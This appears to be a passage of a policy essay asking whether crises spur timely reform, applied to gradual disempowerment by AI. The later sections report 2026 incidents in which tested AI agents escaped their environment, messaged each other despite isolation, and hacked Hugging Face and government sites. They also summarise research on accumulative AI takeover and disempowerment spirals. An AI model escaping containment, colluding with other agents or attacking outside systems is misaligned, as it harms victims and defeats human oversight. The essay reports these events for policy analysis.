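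On 16 August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 earthquake struck the village of Huizinge, and residents filed about 2,500 damage claims. The mining regulator now found that it could not estimate a maximum magnitude for future earthquakes, and in January 2013 it advised the government to cut gas production as soon as possible. The minister commissioned 14 studies instead, and NAM extracted a record amount of gas that year.

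The government acted only after several other things had changed. An advocacy group that residents had founded in 2009 gained national attention after the Huizinge earthquake. From 2015 the courts restricted extraction, and a 2016 law required NAM to prove that its work had not caused the damage. By the end of 2017 NAM had to pay about €1.2 billion in compensation, and strengthening 22,000 buildings was expected to cost about €10 billion. In January 2018 a magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck the village of Zeerijp, and the minister decided to end extraction. It was weaker than the Huizinge earthquake, so severity cannot explain why it had more effect.

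Verdoes and Boin blame the delay on dependence on the gas and on active efforts by NAM and the ministry to keep the problem off the agenda. The gas brought in revenue, and households in four countries had boilers and cookers that needed this type of gas. Replacing it required new plants and waiting for export contracts to expire. Extraction stopped in October 2023, almost 37 years after the earthquake of 1986, and Parliament closed the field permanently in 2024.

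### Antibiotic resistance and climate change

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria. Governments adopted a global action plan in 2015 and held high-level meetings on resistance at the United Nations in 2016 and 2024. In 2006, the EU banned farmers from using antibiotics to fatten animals. But resistant infections directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. The deaths are scattered across hospitals worldwide, and doctors often record another illness as the cause. According to Boin and colleagues, people often treat outbreaks as unfortunate incidents in poor countries.

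Climate change has had far more attention. Governments created an international scientific panel in 1988 and signed treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still about 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. Heatwaves and floods are frequent precursor events, but no single one has ended the debate. Each country also bears the whole cost of its own cuts and gets only part of the benefit. Some places have responded, such as Britain, which roughly halved its emissions between 1990 and 2024. Cutting emissions became easier as the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023.

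### London's smoke and the ozone layer

Londoners had complained about coal smoke for centuries, and smogs killed hundreds of them in several nineteenth-century winters. A 1926 smoke law exempted household fires. From 5 to 9 December 1952, cold, still air trapped the smoke over the city, and about 4,000 more people than usual died in the following weeks. Later researchers put the total as high as 12,000.

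Even this did not produce a quick decision. Ministers played the disaster down at first, and officials blamed many of the later deaths on influenza. In July 1953 the government appointed a committee, which recommended controls on household smoke the next year. When the government hesitated, the Conservative MP Gerald Nabarro introduced his own bill, and ministers promised a government bill. The Clean Air Act became law in July 1956. It let councils ban smoke from whole districts and helped households pay to convert their fireplaces to coke, gas or electricity. Progress was gradual, and another smog killed hundreds of Londoners in December 1962.

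The danger to the ozone layer was even less visible. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage this layer of the atmosphere, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna that required no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. They could see the loss because they had measured ozone there since 1957. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely.

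The ozone hole turned a forecast into something newspapers could show on a map, though nobody had died of it. Negotiations were already under way when it was discovered, and scientists did not prove that CFCs had caused it until just after governments signed the treaty. Industry resistance had also weakened. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

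### What separated the strong responses from the weak ones

The table compares these cases on five conditions that might explain the difference, and adds the American pensions.

| Harm | Symbolic event | Measured indicator | Cause | Substitute | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smoke | Smog of 1952 | Weekly deaths | Coal fires | Available, with grants | The whole capital |
| Ozone loss | Hole reported in 1985 | Readings since 1957 | A few chemical producers | Expected within years | Potentially everyone, including rich countries' voters |
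| Groningen earthquakes | Huizinge in 2012, Zeerijp in 2018 | Seismometers since 1989 | One company, which long denied it | Scarce until about 2018 | One province, which organised late |
| Antibiotic resistance | None | Patchy surveillance | Millions of prescribers and farmers | Few new drugs | Scattered, many in poor countries |
| Climate change | Many, none decisive | Carbon dioxide readings since 1958 | Fossil fuels everywhere | Costly until the 2010s | Mostly poorer or not yet born |
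| Loss of pensions | None after 1963 | Surveys of coverage | Thousands of employers | Costly for employers | Scattered |

Measuring a slow harm seems to be necessary for a quick response, but not sufficient. Without the Antarctic readings, nobody would have known about the ozone hole. But the record of carbon dioxide is one of the best in science, and the response to climate change has still been slow. Knowing the cause is not sufficient either. Dutch investigators established in 1993 that gas extraction was causing earthquakes, and extraction continued for another 30 years.

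The availability of a cheap substitute comes closest to separating the cases where institutions acted from those where they didn't. London households could burn coke, and chemical firms could expect to sell replacements for CFCs. The Dutch government gave up its gas once the gas had become expensive, and the response to climate change picked up as solar power became cheap. This counts against premise 2, because the price of a substitute has little to do with how severe the harm is. But a government that acts early can also make the substitute cheaper, since DuPont had little reason to develop replacements for CFCs until it expected regulation.

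The victims' influence also matters. Smog entered the homes of both ministers and voters, whereas Groningen received about 1% of the income from the gas and suffered most of the damage. Its residents won only after they could vote, sue and organise effectively enough to make the state bear some of the cost.

Six cases, chosen because they are well known, are not enough to determine how much each condition contributes. But they are evidence that gradual harms can produce triggers. A gradual harm can cause sudden episodes, as coal smoke did, and a measurement can act as a trigger, as the ozone readings did.

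Drift is the hardest case because no single event marks its losses. When Studebaker closed its plant, thousands of workers lost their pensions at once, and Congress eventually passed a law. The later move from pensions to savings accounts affected many more people, but employers made the change at different times, and workers often noticed what they had lost only when they retired. In 2006 Congress made it easier for employers to enrol staff in the accounts automatically, but workers still bore the investment risk.

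## Would gradual disempowerment by AI produce a trigger?

Governments dealt with some slow harms once something like the London smog of 1952 or the ozone readings from Antarctica made them urgent. Premise 4 of the reply from crises is that gradual disempowerment by AI would set off a burst of reform in the same way, while institutions can still act. No past case can settle whether it would, so the argument depends on how people and governments would behave in a situation nobody has seen.

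People who doubt premise 4 tend not to distinguish three claims: that no striking event would occur, that one would occur but people would mistake it for some other problem, and that people would understand it only when they could no longer do much about it. Evidence against one claim may not count against the others. For instance, a wave of layoffs would count against the first claim, but not against the second if voters saw it only as a shortage of jobs.

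### Losses that need no single event

Kulveit and colleagues argue that small improvements in AI are enough to disempower people gradually, without any breakthrough. Each decision to hand work to a machine makes sense to the person making it, but nobody decides on the combined effect. When the change comes through a thousand software purchases, opponents have no single event to protest against, as they would if a government cancelled an election.

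Changes in the economy, culture and the state could also reinforce one another. People who lose power in one area can normally use another to regain it, as when voters elect a government that taxes a monopoly. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these corrections too. For example, if AI left fewer people in work, unions would have fewer members, political parties would care less about what unions wanted, and tax law might come to favour the owners of AI.

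*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on AI and culture, goes further. People can notice, at least in principle, that they have lost a job or that their vote counts for less. But they judge what is worth keeping by preferences they got from their culture. If AI systems produced most of the stories, music and advice that people take in, their tastes might shift, and they would experience this as wanting different things. Boycotts and elections would be of little use, because nobody would feel that they had lost anything.

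This argument is hard to test because people would be content both if it were true and if nothing had gone wrong. It is also more convincing for a change over several generations than for one that takes ten or fifteen years. Adults who remember an earlier culture often complain loudly about a new one, and many people already object to music and pictures made by AI. Rapid change makes AI hard to regulate, but it may also make AI's effects easier to notice.

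### Events that people explain in other ways

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) expects many striking events. She contrasts a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" path, on which many smaller harms weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, criminals break into household devices, fake videos ruin public debate, automated trading unsettles the markets, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. People at first treat the break-ins as isolated incidents and only gradually recognise a pattern.

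Kasirzadeh sees a similar habit among specialists. Some study bias and privacy while others study catastrophes, and because they use different terms and methods, risks can build up unnoticed in the gaps between them. Governments divide the work too. In her scenario, a data protection authority might investigate the household break-ins, a financial regulator the market crashes and a labour ministry the lost jobs. Each could do its work well without noticing that the problems are connected.

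The wrong explanation would often be hard to correct because it would be partly right. If an automated benefits system wrongly cut off thousands of people, the faulty software would be a real cause, and the ministry should repair it. But once the software worked properly, the ministry would have good reason to let it decide more cases.

A Dutch case shows that organised citizens can turn such a harm into a political issue, but that their victory can be narrow. The government's SyRI system combined personal records from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups sued with support from a trade union federation, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the system because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The ruling left the government free to automate other parts of the welfare state. *Systemic Risks of Interacting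 AI* (2025) argues that campaigns like this one provide a correction that no feedback inside an automated system can, because they reopen the public debate about what the state ought to do. But officials tend to take such criticism as a challenge to their authority, and many citizens become resigned.

### When the harm weakens the response

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a threat reduces people's ability to respond to it. Its example is a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses, corrupt the police and frighten critics into silence, and each success makes the next one easier. The paper offers this loop as a possible answer to the common objection that people would stop something if it got bad enough.

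They divide the ability to respond into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (acting together). AI could plausibly weaken all three. Officials who get most of their information from AI summaries may not see what the summaries leave out. A ministry that has dismissed the staff who handled claims cannot easily switch off the software that replaced them. A strike puts little pressure on an employer whose machines keep running.

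In such a spiral, the point of no return usually comes well before people have lost everything, and nobody can say exactly when it comes. A weakened society also becomes vulnerable to unrelated dangers, much as people with untreated HIV die of infections that a healthy immune system would control. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit having no tight argument that most existential risks take this form, and they think people may well regain control early on.

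Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with a cyberattack that cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Nobody could overlook this, but years of fake news have destroyed the trust needed for a joint response, so the shock sets off collapse. The argument that crises can speed up institutions depends on shocks setting off reform, as this attack might have done a decade earlier.

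### An illustration with falling capacity

The earlier threshold illustration, in which the gap between problem and policy grows by 1 unit a year, assumed that the government's capacity to close the gap never declines. Suppose instead that this capacity starts at 10 units and falls by 0.5 a year (these numbers are also made up), and that the government can close the gap only while its capacity is at least as large as the gap. After *t* years the gap is *t* and the capacity is 10 − 0.5*t*, so the government can no longer close the gap once *t* passes 10/1.5, or about 6.7 years.

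| Year | Gap | Response capacity | Can the government close the gap? | Visible gap if half is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | Yes | 2.5 |
| 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Only just | 3.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | No | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | No | 5 |

An alarm that sounds when the gap reaches 5 works, because the government still has a capacity of 7.5, which is enough to close the gap. An alarm set at 8 sounds too late, so the high-friction country from the earlier illustration, which acted only at 8, would never catch up. If officials can see only half the gap, the alarm set at 5 doesn't sound until year 10, which is also too late. To work, it would have to be set below about 3.3.

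The time between the alarm and the remedy also matters. The Dodd-Frank Act became law 22 months after Lehman failed. If a law took that long here, an alarm at 5 with the whole gap visible would lead to a law in year 6.8, about two months too late.

The result depends on how fast capacity falls. If it fell by 0.1 a year, the deadline would move to about year 9.1 and the alarm set at 8 would work. Nobody has measured how fast AI is reducing the ability of governments and citizens to respond, or established that it is doing so at all. Much of the disagreement over premise 4 comes from different guesses about that rate.

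### The case that people would fight back

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that stories of a smooth decline leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He reads their scenarios as showing a society sliding towards catastrophe while its members look on.

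He expects resistance instead, as in earlier periods of rapid technological change. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already begun. Protesters have gone on hunger strike, people have tried to corrupt training data, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won rules on how studios may use AI. Jedlička does not think these protests are large enough to stop the spread of AI. But many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

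People can also act on what they expect. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. A forecast about AI could instead prevent what it predicts. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to change how companies develop it or governments regulate it. This could happen before the technology arrives.

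If Jedlička is right, the illustration is too pessimistic, because its alarm responds only to harm that has already happened. A movement that formed in year 2, out of fear of future harm, would start when the government's capacity was 9 and the gap was 2.

Friction theory partly supports Jedlička. It predicts that slow pressure can end in a sudden change of policy without any disaster, as happened with American pensions in 1950, so quiet years are poor evidence that nothing will happen. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time, and that unrest might then break out without apparent warning.

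The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work on thresholds Jedlička cites, gave one reason why nobody can predict such outbreaks. In his example, 100 people stand in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others have started. One person will riot alone, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter had needed two, only one person would have rioted, although the crowd's mood would have been almost the same.

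### Whether resistance would succeed

Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but conflict does not always bring reform. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička notes that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. British workers gained more later in the century, through unions and the vote, but factories could not run without them then, and AI might remove that advantage.

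The automated policing that Kulveit and colleagues expect could also stop a protest before it grew. In Granovetter's example, police who could identify and detain the one or two people willing to go first would prevent the riot. Jedlička argues that the gradual scenarios assume such policing too readily. He has a point about timing, since a government would have to build the system while it still depended on police officers, engineers and taxpayers who might object. But he does not show that they would object.

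Efforts to resist AI would also meet opposition. Jedlička predicts a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs or profits depend on AI. Others may become fond of AI companions and take their side, while some will resent being watched or guided by machines. American school shootings show that when two organised camps fight over an issue, shocking events may change very little.

His criticism applies more strongly to Kasirzadeh's scenario than to the general hypothesis. By late 1932 more than a fifth of American workers were unemployed, and voters threw out their president. It is hard to believe that losing nearly 40% of existing jobs would leave politics as quiet as her account suggests. She says redistribution falls short because companies resist the taxes needed to pay for a basic income, but that assumes companies already have more influence than voters.

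Kulveit and colleagues can defend their paper more easily because they wrote it as a warning, and a strong public reaction to a warning does not show that it was mistaken. Jedlička cautions against survivorship bias, since we draw our lessons from societies that escaped the traps their technologies created, and he does not claim that people will always be so lucky.

### Rivals who carry on after a warning

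The argument that crises can make institutions act fast enough assumes that people who recognise a danger will change course. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rivals in a race may see the danger clearly and carry on. In his model, two sides, such as the United States and China, compete to launch an AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. The winner takes everything, but if the AI goes wrong, both sides suffer the same catastrophe.

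Let π be the chance that the AI does what its makers want, V the value of winning, D the damage to each side if it goes wrong, and I the cost of launching. The expected payoffs are:

- For the side that launches: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- For the side that waits while its rival launches: −(1 − π)D

The damage term D is the same whether a side launches or waits, so it cancels when the side compares the two. Launching beats waiting whenever V is greater than I/π, whatever the size of D.

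Suppose π is 0.5, D is 200 and I is 10. Each side prefers to launch first if winning is worth more than 20, but a launch has a positive expected payoff only if winning is worth more than 220. Between those values, each side launches even though it expects a net loss. If a disaster convinced both sides that D was 400, the first threshold would stay at 20 and the second would rise to 420, widening the range in which they race against their own interest.

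A warning could even speed them up if each side believed its own AI was safer than its rival's. With D at 200, a side that put its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 40% would want to launch first even if winning were worth nothing, to prevent its rival's more dangerous launch.

Tan's one exception is that a limited disaster could work if it led regulators to change the payoffs. They might penalize a side that launches an AI that goes wrong, or make the winner share the gains. In the example, a penalty of 100 would raise the value at which the sides start racing from 20 to 120, and sharing the gains equally would leave neither side any reason to rush.

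The conclusion rests on strong assumptions. The cancellation happens because a side that waits faces the same risk from its rival's launch. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting preserves the peace, so a larger D makes an attack less attractive. He also cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the choice before a race starts. They find that both sides can stably hold back if the expected cost of a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. A warning might therefore work if it came early enough, or if each side could check that the other had stopped.

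A disaster would also give the rivals evidence about π, which does not cancel out. If it halved their estimate of π to 0.25, each would start racing at 40 instead of 20. This would restrain them somewhat, but far from enough, because launching would then have a positive expected payoff only above 640.

The model only partly fits gradual disempowerment. Most of the decisions that lead to disempowerment are like a bank's choice to automate its loans, and a bank that automates second still keeps many of its customers. Tan's argument applies better to governments and the leading AI developers, and their reactions to the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 are a first test of it. The argument also helps explain why a government that recognised the loss of human influence might hesitate to require human decision-makers while its competitors did not.

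### Young workers and the first signs in the labour market

A sudden loss of jobs is the most obvious possible trigger, and by 2026 there were signs of strain but no general shock. In August the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. AI was also spreading through American business at a moderate pace. The share of firms that reported using it had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published the same month.

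The gap among young workers could become politically important because it affects an identifiable group, many of whom have degrees and parents who vote. Jedlička argues that whether AI causes a layoff matters less for politics than whether the public blames AI for it. Other factors, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of the gap, but people could still organise around it.

The same evidence also fits the view that no trigger is coming. If employers respond to AI mostly by hiring fewer beginners, there are no mass layoffs or factory closures to serve as a trigger. A graduate who applies for fifty jobs without success may blame the economy or herself rather than AI. Europe's high youth unemployment after 2008 was far more visible, and governments still struggled to respond together.

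Even mass layoffs might lead people to ask for the wrong remedy. An income from the state would relieve the hardship and much of the pressure for reform, but it would not restore people's influence over the economy.

Neither side has published a list of predictions, but their arguments suggest what each would expect over the next few years.

| | If people resist in time | If no trigger comes in time |
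|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Losses spread to older workers, who blame AI | Firms hire fewer people, and unemployment rises slowly or not at all |
| Protest | Strikes and election campaigns make employers change their plans | Campaigns win changes to single systems, as in the SyRI case |
| Law | Binding limits on replacing people in important decisions | Payments and retraining, while governments postpone the limits |
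| Public mood | More people say that they are losing control over their lives | Most people say that AI is useful to them |

A quiet decade would fit the view that AI is doing little harm, the view that people are losing influence without noticing, and Jedlička's view that unrest can follow a long calm. The share of national income that goes to wages, long steady in the United States, would help distinguish these views. It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, but a drop of several percentage points within a few years in the industries that had automated most, while politics stayed calm, would be a strong sign of disempowerment without a trigger.

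## What the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 set in motion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. This break-in and the similar incidents that companies later disclosed are the closest thing so far to a crisis caused by AI, so they test premise 2 of the reply from crises, that severe problems reliably set off bursts of reform.

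The incidents test premise 4, that gradual disempowerment would set off a burst of institutional change in time, only indirectly. An agent that breaks out of a test is disobeying, whereas people could lose their influence to systems that do exactly what their owners ask. But the response to the incidents shows how lawmakers behave when AI alarms them, and whether rules written against disobedient agents would help against a slow loss of influence.

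### Break-ins during tests

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents left the testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

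At the end of July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organisations during security tests. More followed. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a hearing on 30 September, by which time AI companies had admitted that their models had hacked government websites as well as private firms.

### Less than five months of responses

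| Date in 2026 | Response | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Still in committee in late November |
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its model training for two weeks | The company's own decision |
| 3 September | Two members of the House introduce the Stop Rogue AI Act | Not passed |
| 23–24 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a ban on superintelligence | Referred to committees |
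| 29 September | Six chief executives sign a safety accord with President Trump | Voluntary |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue agents | None |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | New majorities sit from January 2027 |
| 19 November | Members of the House launch an AI safety caucus | Can propose bills but not pass them |

Companies were the quickest to halt work. After the August pause, the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models because agents had probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and nobody outside the company had a vote on the timing.

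Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. Little happened after that, and on 3 September Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, called Washington slow to respond. Activity picked up over the next two weeks, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products might threaten human existence. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, credits those warnings with reviving stalled bills.

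The revival came too late in the electoral calendar. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess. By 29 September, talks on a bill between senators from both parties had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On the same day, Trump announced the accord, in which the companies promised internal controls and audits. He called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

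By 4 December Congress had not passed any law in response to the incidents. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found several bills and drafts but no clear agreement on what a final law should contain. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets on 3 January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

State legislatures did more. California adopted AI laws in September, and a policy specialist quoted by AP said several states had begun passing such laws aggressively, which put pressure on Congress.

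### What was already under way in June

The break-in did not cause everything that came after it. Illinois signed a law on auditing AI developers before it happened. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a month of unusual federal activity before there was any rogue agent to respond to. Trump signed an order that asked developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government review. His administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from the public, then lifted the controls at the end of the month.

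Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also published a 269-page draft law in June that would have required the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents. The draft became the FRONTIER Act, one of the main bills in the autumn debate. Much of what lawmakers proposed after the rogue-agent incidents had existed before them, as with bank supervision after 2008.

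The incidents probably did prompt the bills aimed specifically at agents, and they gave lawmakers a common example to cite. In Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the founders of the new House caucus give the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as their reason for acting. Besides its three co-chairs, the caucus has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026), Smalley considers the Republican membership notable because the White House opposes regulation.

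### The break-in as a focusing event

The break-in meets some of Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event better than others. It was sudden, since the attack lasted days and became public within the same week. It was unusual in July but less so by late September, when several companies had similar incidents to report. That may not matter much if O'Donovan is right that policy windows open through repeated failures.

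The incidents did little direct harm and drew attention mainly because they showed that greater harm was possible. At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, talked about agents that might crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, neither of which had happened.

The break-in is furthest from meeting the criterion that harm should fall on a definable community. Its victims were a handful of organisations, and no town or occupation had suffered enough to organise around it. The incidents partly meet the criterion that the public and officials learn of an event together. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in promptly, but Anthropic's disclosure covered tests that went back to April. Without a general duty to report, companies largely decide what others learn and when.

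Kingdon's three streams had also developed unevenly. Officials and the public recognised a problem. In a September poll that AP cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. There were many proposals, but their supporters disagreed on whether a federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from adding their own duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed by the end of the month.

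Politics was the main obstacle in September, and the election removed only part of it. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so a united Democratic side would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global risks, expects that a strong bill would not get those votes without a shock at least as great as the summer's. This is a guess, and he advocates strict rules, but the arithmetic behind it is sound.

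### Voters who rejected the buildings

The election looks at first like the mobilisation Jedlička predicts, in which people resist AI before it does the most harm. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters said that AI and data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Voters in ten states also voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. The industry won only one of these contests, according to the tally in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, though other trackers count the measures differently.

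Yet the poll grouped AI with data centres, so it cannot separate fear of rogue agents from anger about electricity bills. Some reports of it mention only data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more to voters, and Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth cause of the swing against the Republicans. Democrats would probably have gained seats without any break-in. The election was also a window that everybody knew would open, on a date the incidents did not set.

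Data centres meet the criterion that the break-in did not meet. Their neighbours can complain about noise, land and power prices, and often have a say in whether a data centre gets built, because companies need their land, their electricity and their council's permission. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Some of the opposition may be about jobs. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group for AI safety, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for people's fear of being replaced at work. If he is right, this is a case of a trigger leading to the wrong remedy. A voter worried about losing her job to AI can help stop a data centre in her county, but the company can build it in another state and sell the same software to her employer.

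### Whether five months is slow

The lack of a law by early December is weak evidence against the reply from crises. Congress passed a reporting law 15 months after the SolarWinds breach became public, and the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman failed. Five months after Lehman failed, the Treasury was four months away from publishing its plan for permanent reform. Starting from 16 July 2026, Congress would pass a law in October 2027 at the SolarWinds pace and in May 2028 at the Dodd-Frank pace.

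Those dates are less reassuring than the comparison. Wiblin cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. The laws would also take time to work. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 90 days to write its rules, and the Stop Rogue AI Act gives the federal standards agency a year to produce standards that would be voluntary for most organisations. The closest AI equivalent to the 18-day bank rescue would be a bill that lets officials halt a dangerous system at once, and Congress has not passed such a bill.

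Lieu and Moran's speed also had a drawback. Their bill covers incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and the agents used a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the law would cover an incident like the one that prompted it. This is an early reason to doubt premise 3, that the reforms fit the problem, although the sponsors can still change the wording.

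### A scandal that moved Congress in five weeks

Another event that autumn made AI legislation move much faster. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed that a woman close to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former employer, a large Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang admitted to an affair but has said that he never believed she was a spy.

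Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. As in 2008 and 2020, an executive decision came before a statute. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

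The three bills were already months old when the scandal broke. A similar measure had failed in 2025, when Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. The scandal weakened the bills' main opponent at a time of year when they could be attached to a bill that had to pass. It did not supply a new idea or show that chips were more dangerous than before. The bills on rogue agents followed a more obviously alarming event, but they had no agreed text, and the president still opposed binding rules.

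### Which harms the proposals address

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The table sorts 20 of the better-known bills and announced proposals, several of them from before July, by the main harm each addresses. Many of the 20 appear in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

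| Main harm | Number | Examples | Progress by 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI, and unsafe or insecure models | 12 | AI Kill Switch Act, FRONTIER Act, Stop Rogue AI Act, liability for hacking by agents | In committee or in draft |
| Costs of data centres | 3 | Protection for electricity customers, disclosure of energy and water use | The Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up one bill |
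| Chips reaching China | 3 | AI Overwatch Act, Chip Security Act, Match Act | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Lost jobs | 2 | A fund for retraining, a commission on the future economy | Introduced or proposed |
| Concentration of power | 0 | – | – |

Sorting the bills by main purpose hides some overlap, and a longer list might include one on concentrated power. Still, the incidents and the fears they raised account for most of the 12 bills in the largest group, and the groups on electricity and China had advanced furthest.

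Four of the 20 proposals touch on the slow loss of human influence. The two on jobs deal with one of its causes. Senator Mark Warner's fund includes grants for employers who keep their staff, which would help people hold on to the influence that comes from being needed at work if the grants were large enough to outweigh the savings from automation. The commission would only recommend measures.

The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar introduced covers AI that could disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The definition is based on what a single system can do, so the ban would not apply to a thousand ordinary programs that replace clerks and loan officers. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and that pause would slow gradual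 disempowerment. The bill is one of the proposals least likely to survive a veto.

The closest wording is in a bill that Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. The Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which could include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". That fairly describes parts of gradual disempowerment. But testing one model at a time is a poor way to detect an erosion that comes from thousands of firms each buying software that works as advertised. None of the 20 bills would require a firm or ministry to keep people in charge of important decisions.

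### Whether alarm about agents helps against a slow loss

The response to the rogue agents may be the start of a general capacity to govern AI. Incident reports, outside auditors and officials with technical knowledge would be useful for more than the problem that led to them. Just as payroll deductions for pensions made wartime tax withholding easier, a power to demand records of what a company's agents do might make it easier to demand figures on how many benefit claims or loans machines decide. The House caucus plans to bring in experts whenever there is an AI incident or other important development, which would also teach members outside the relevant committees something about AI.

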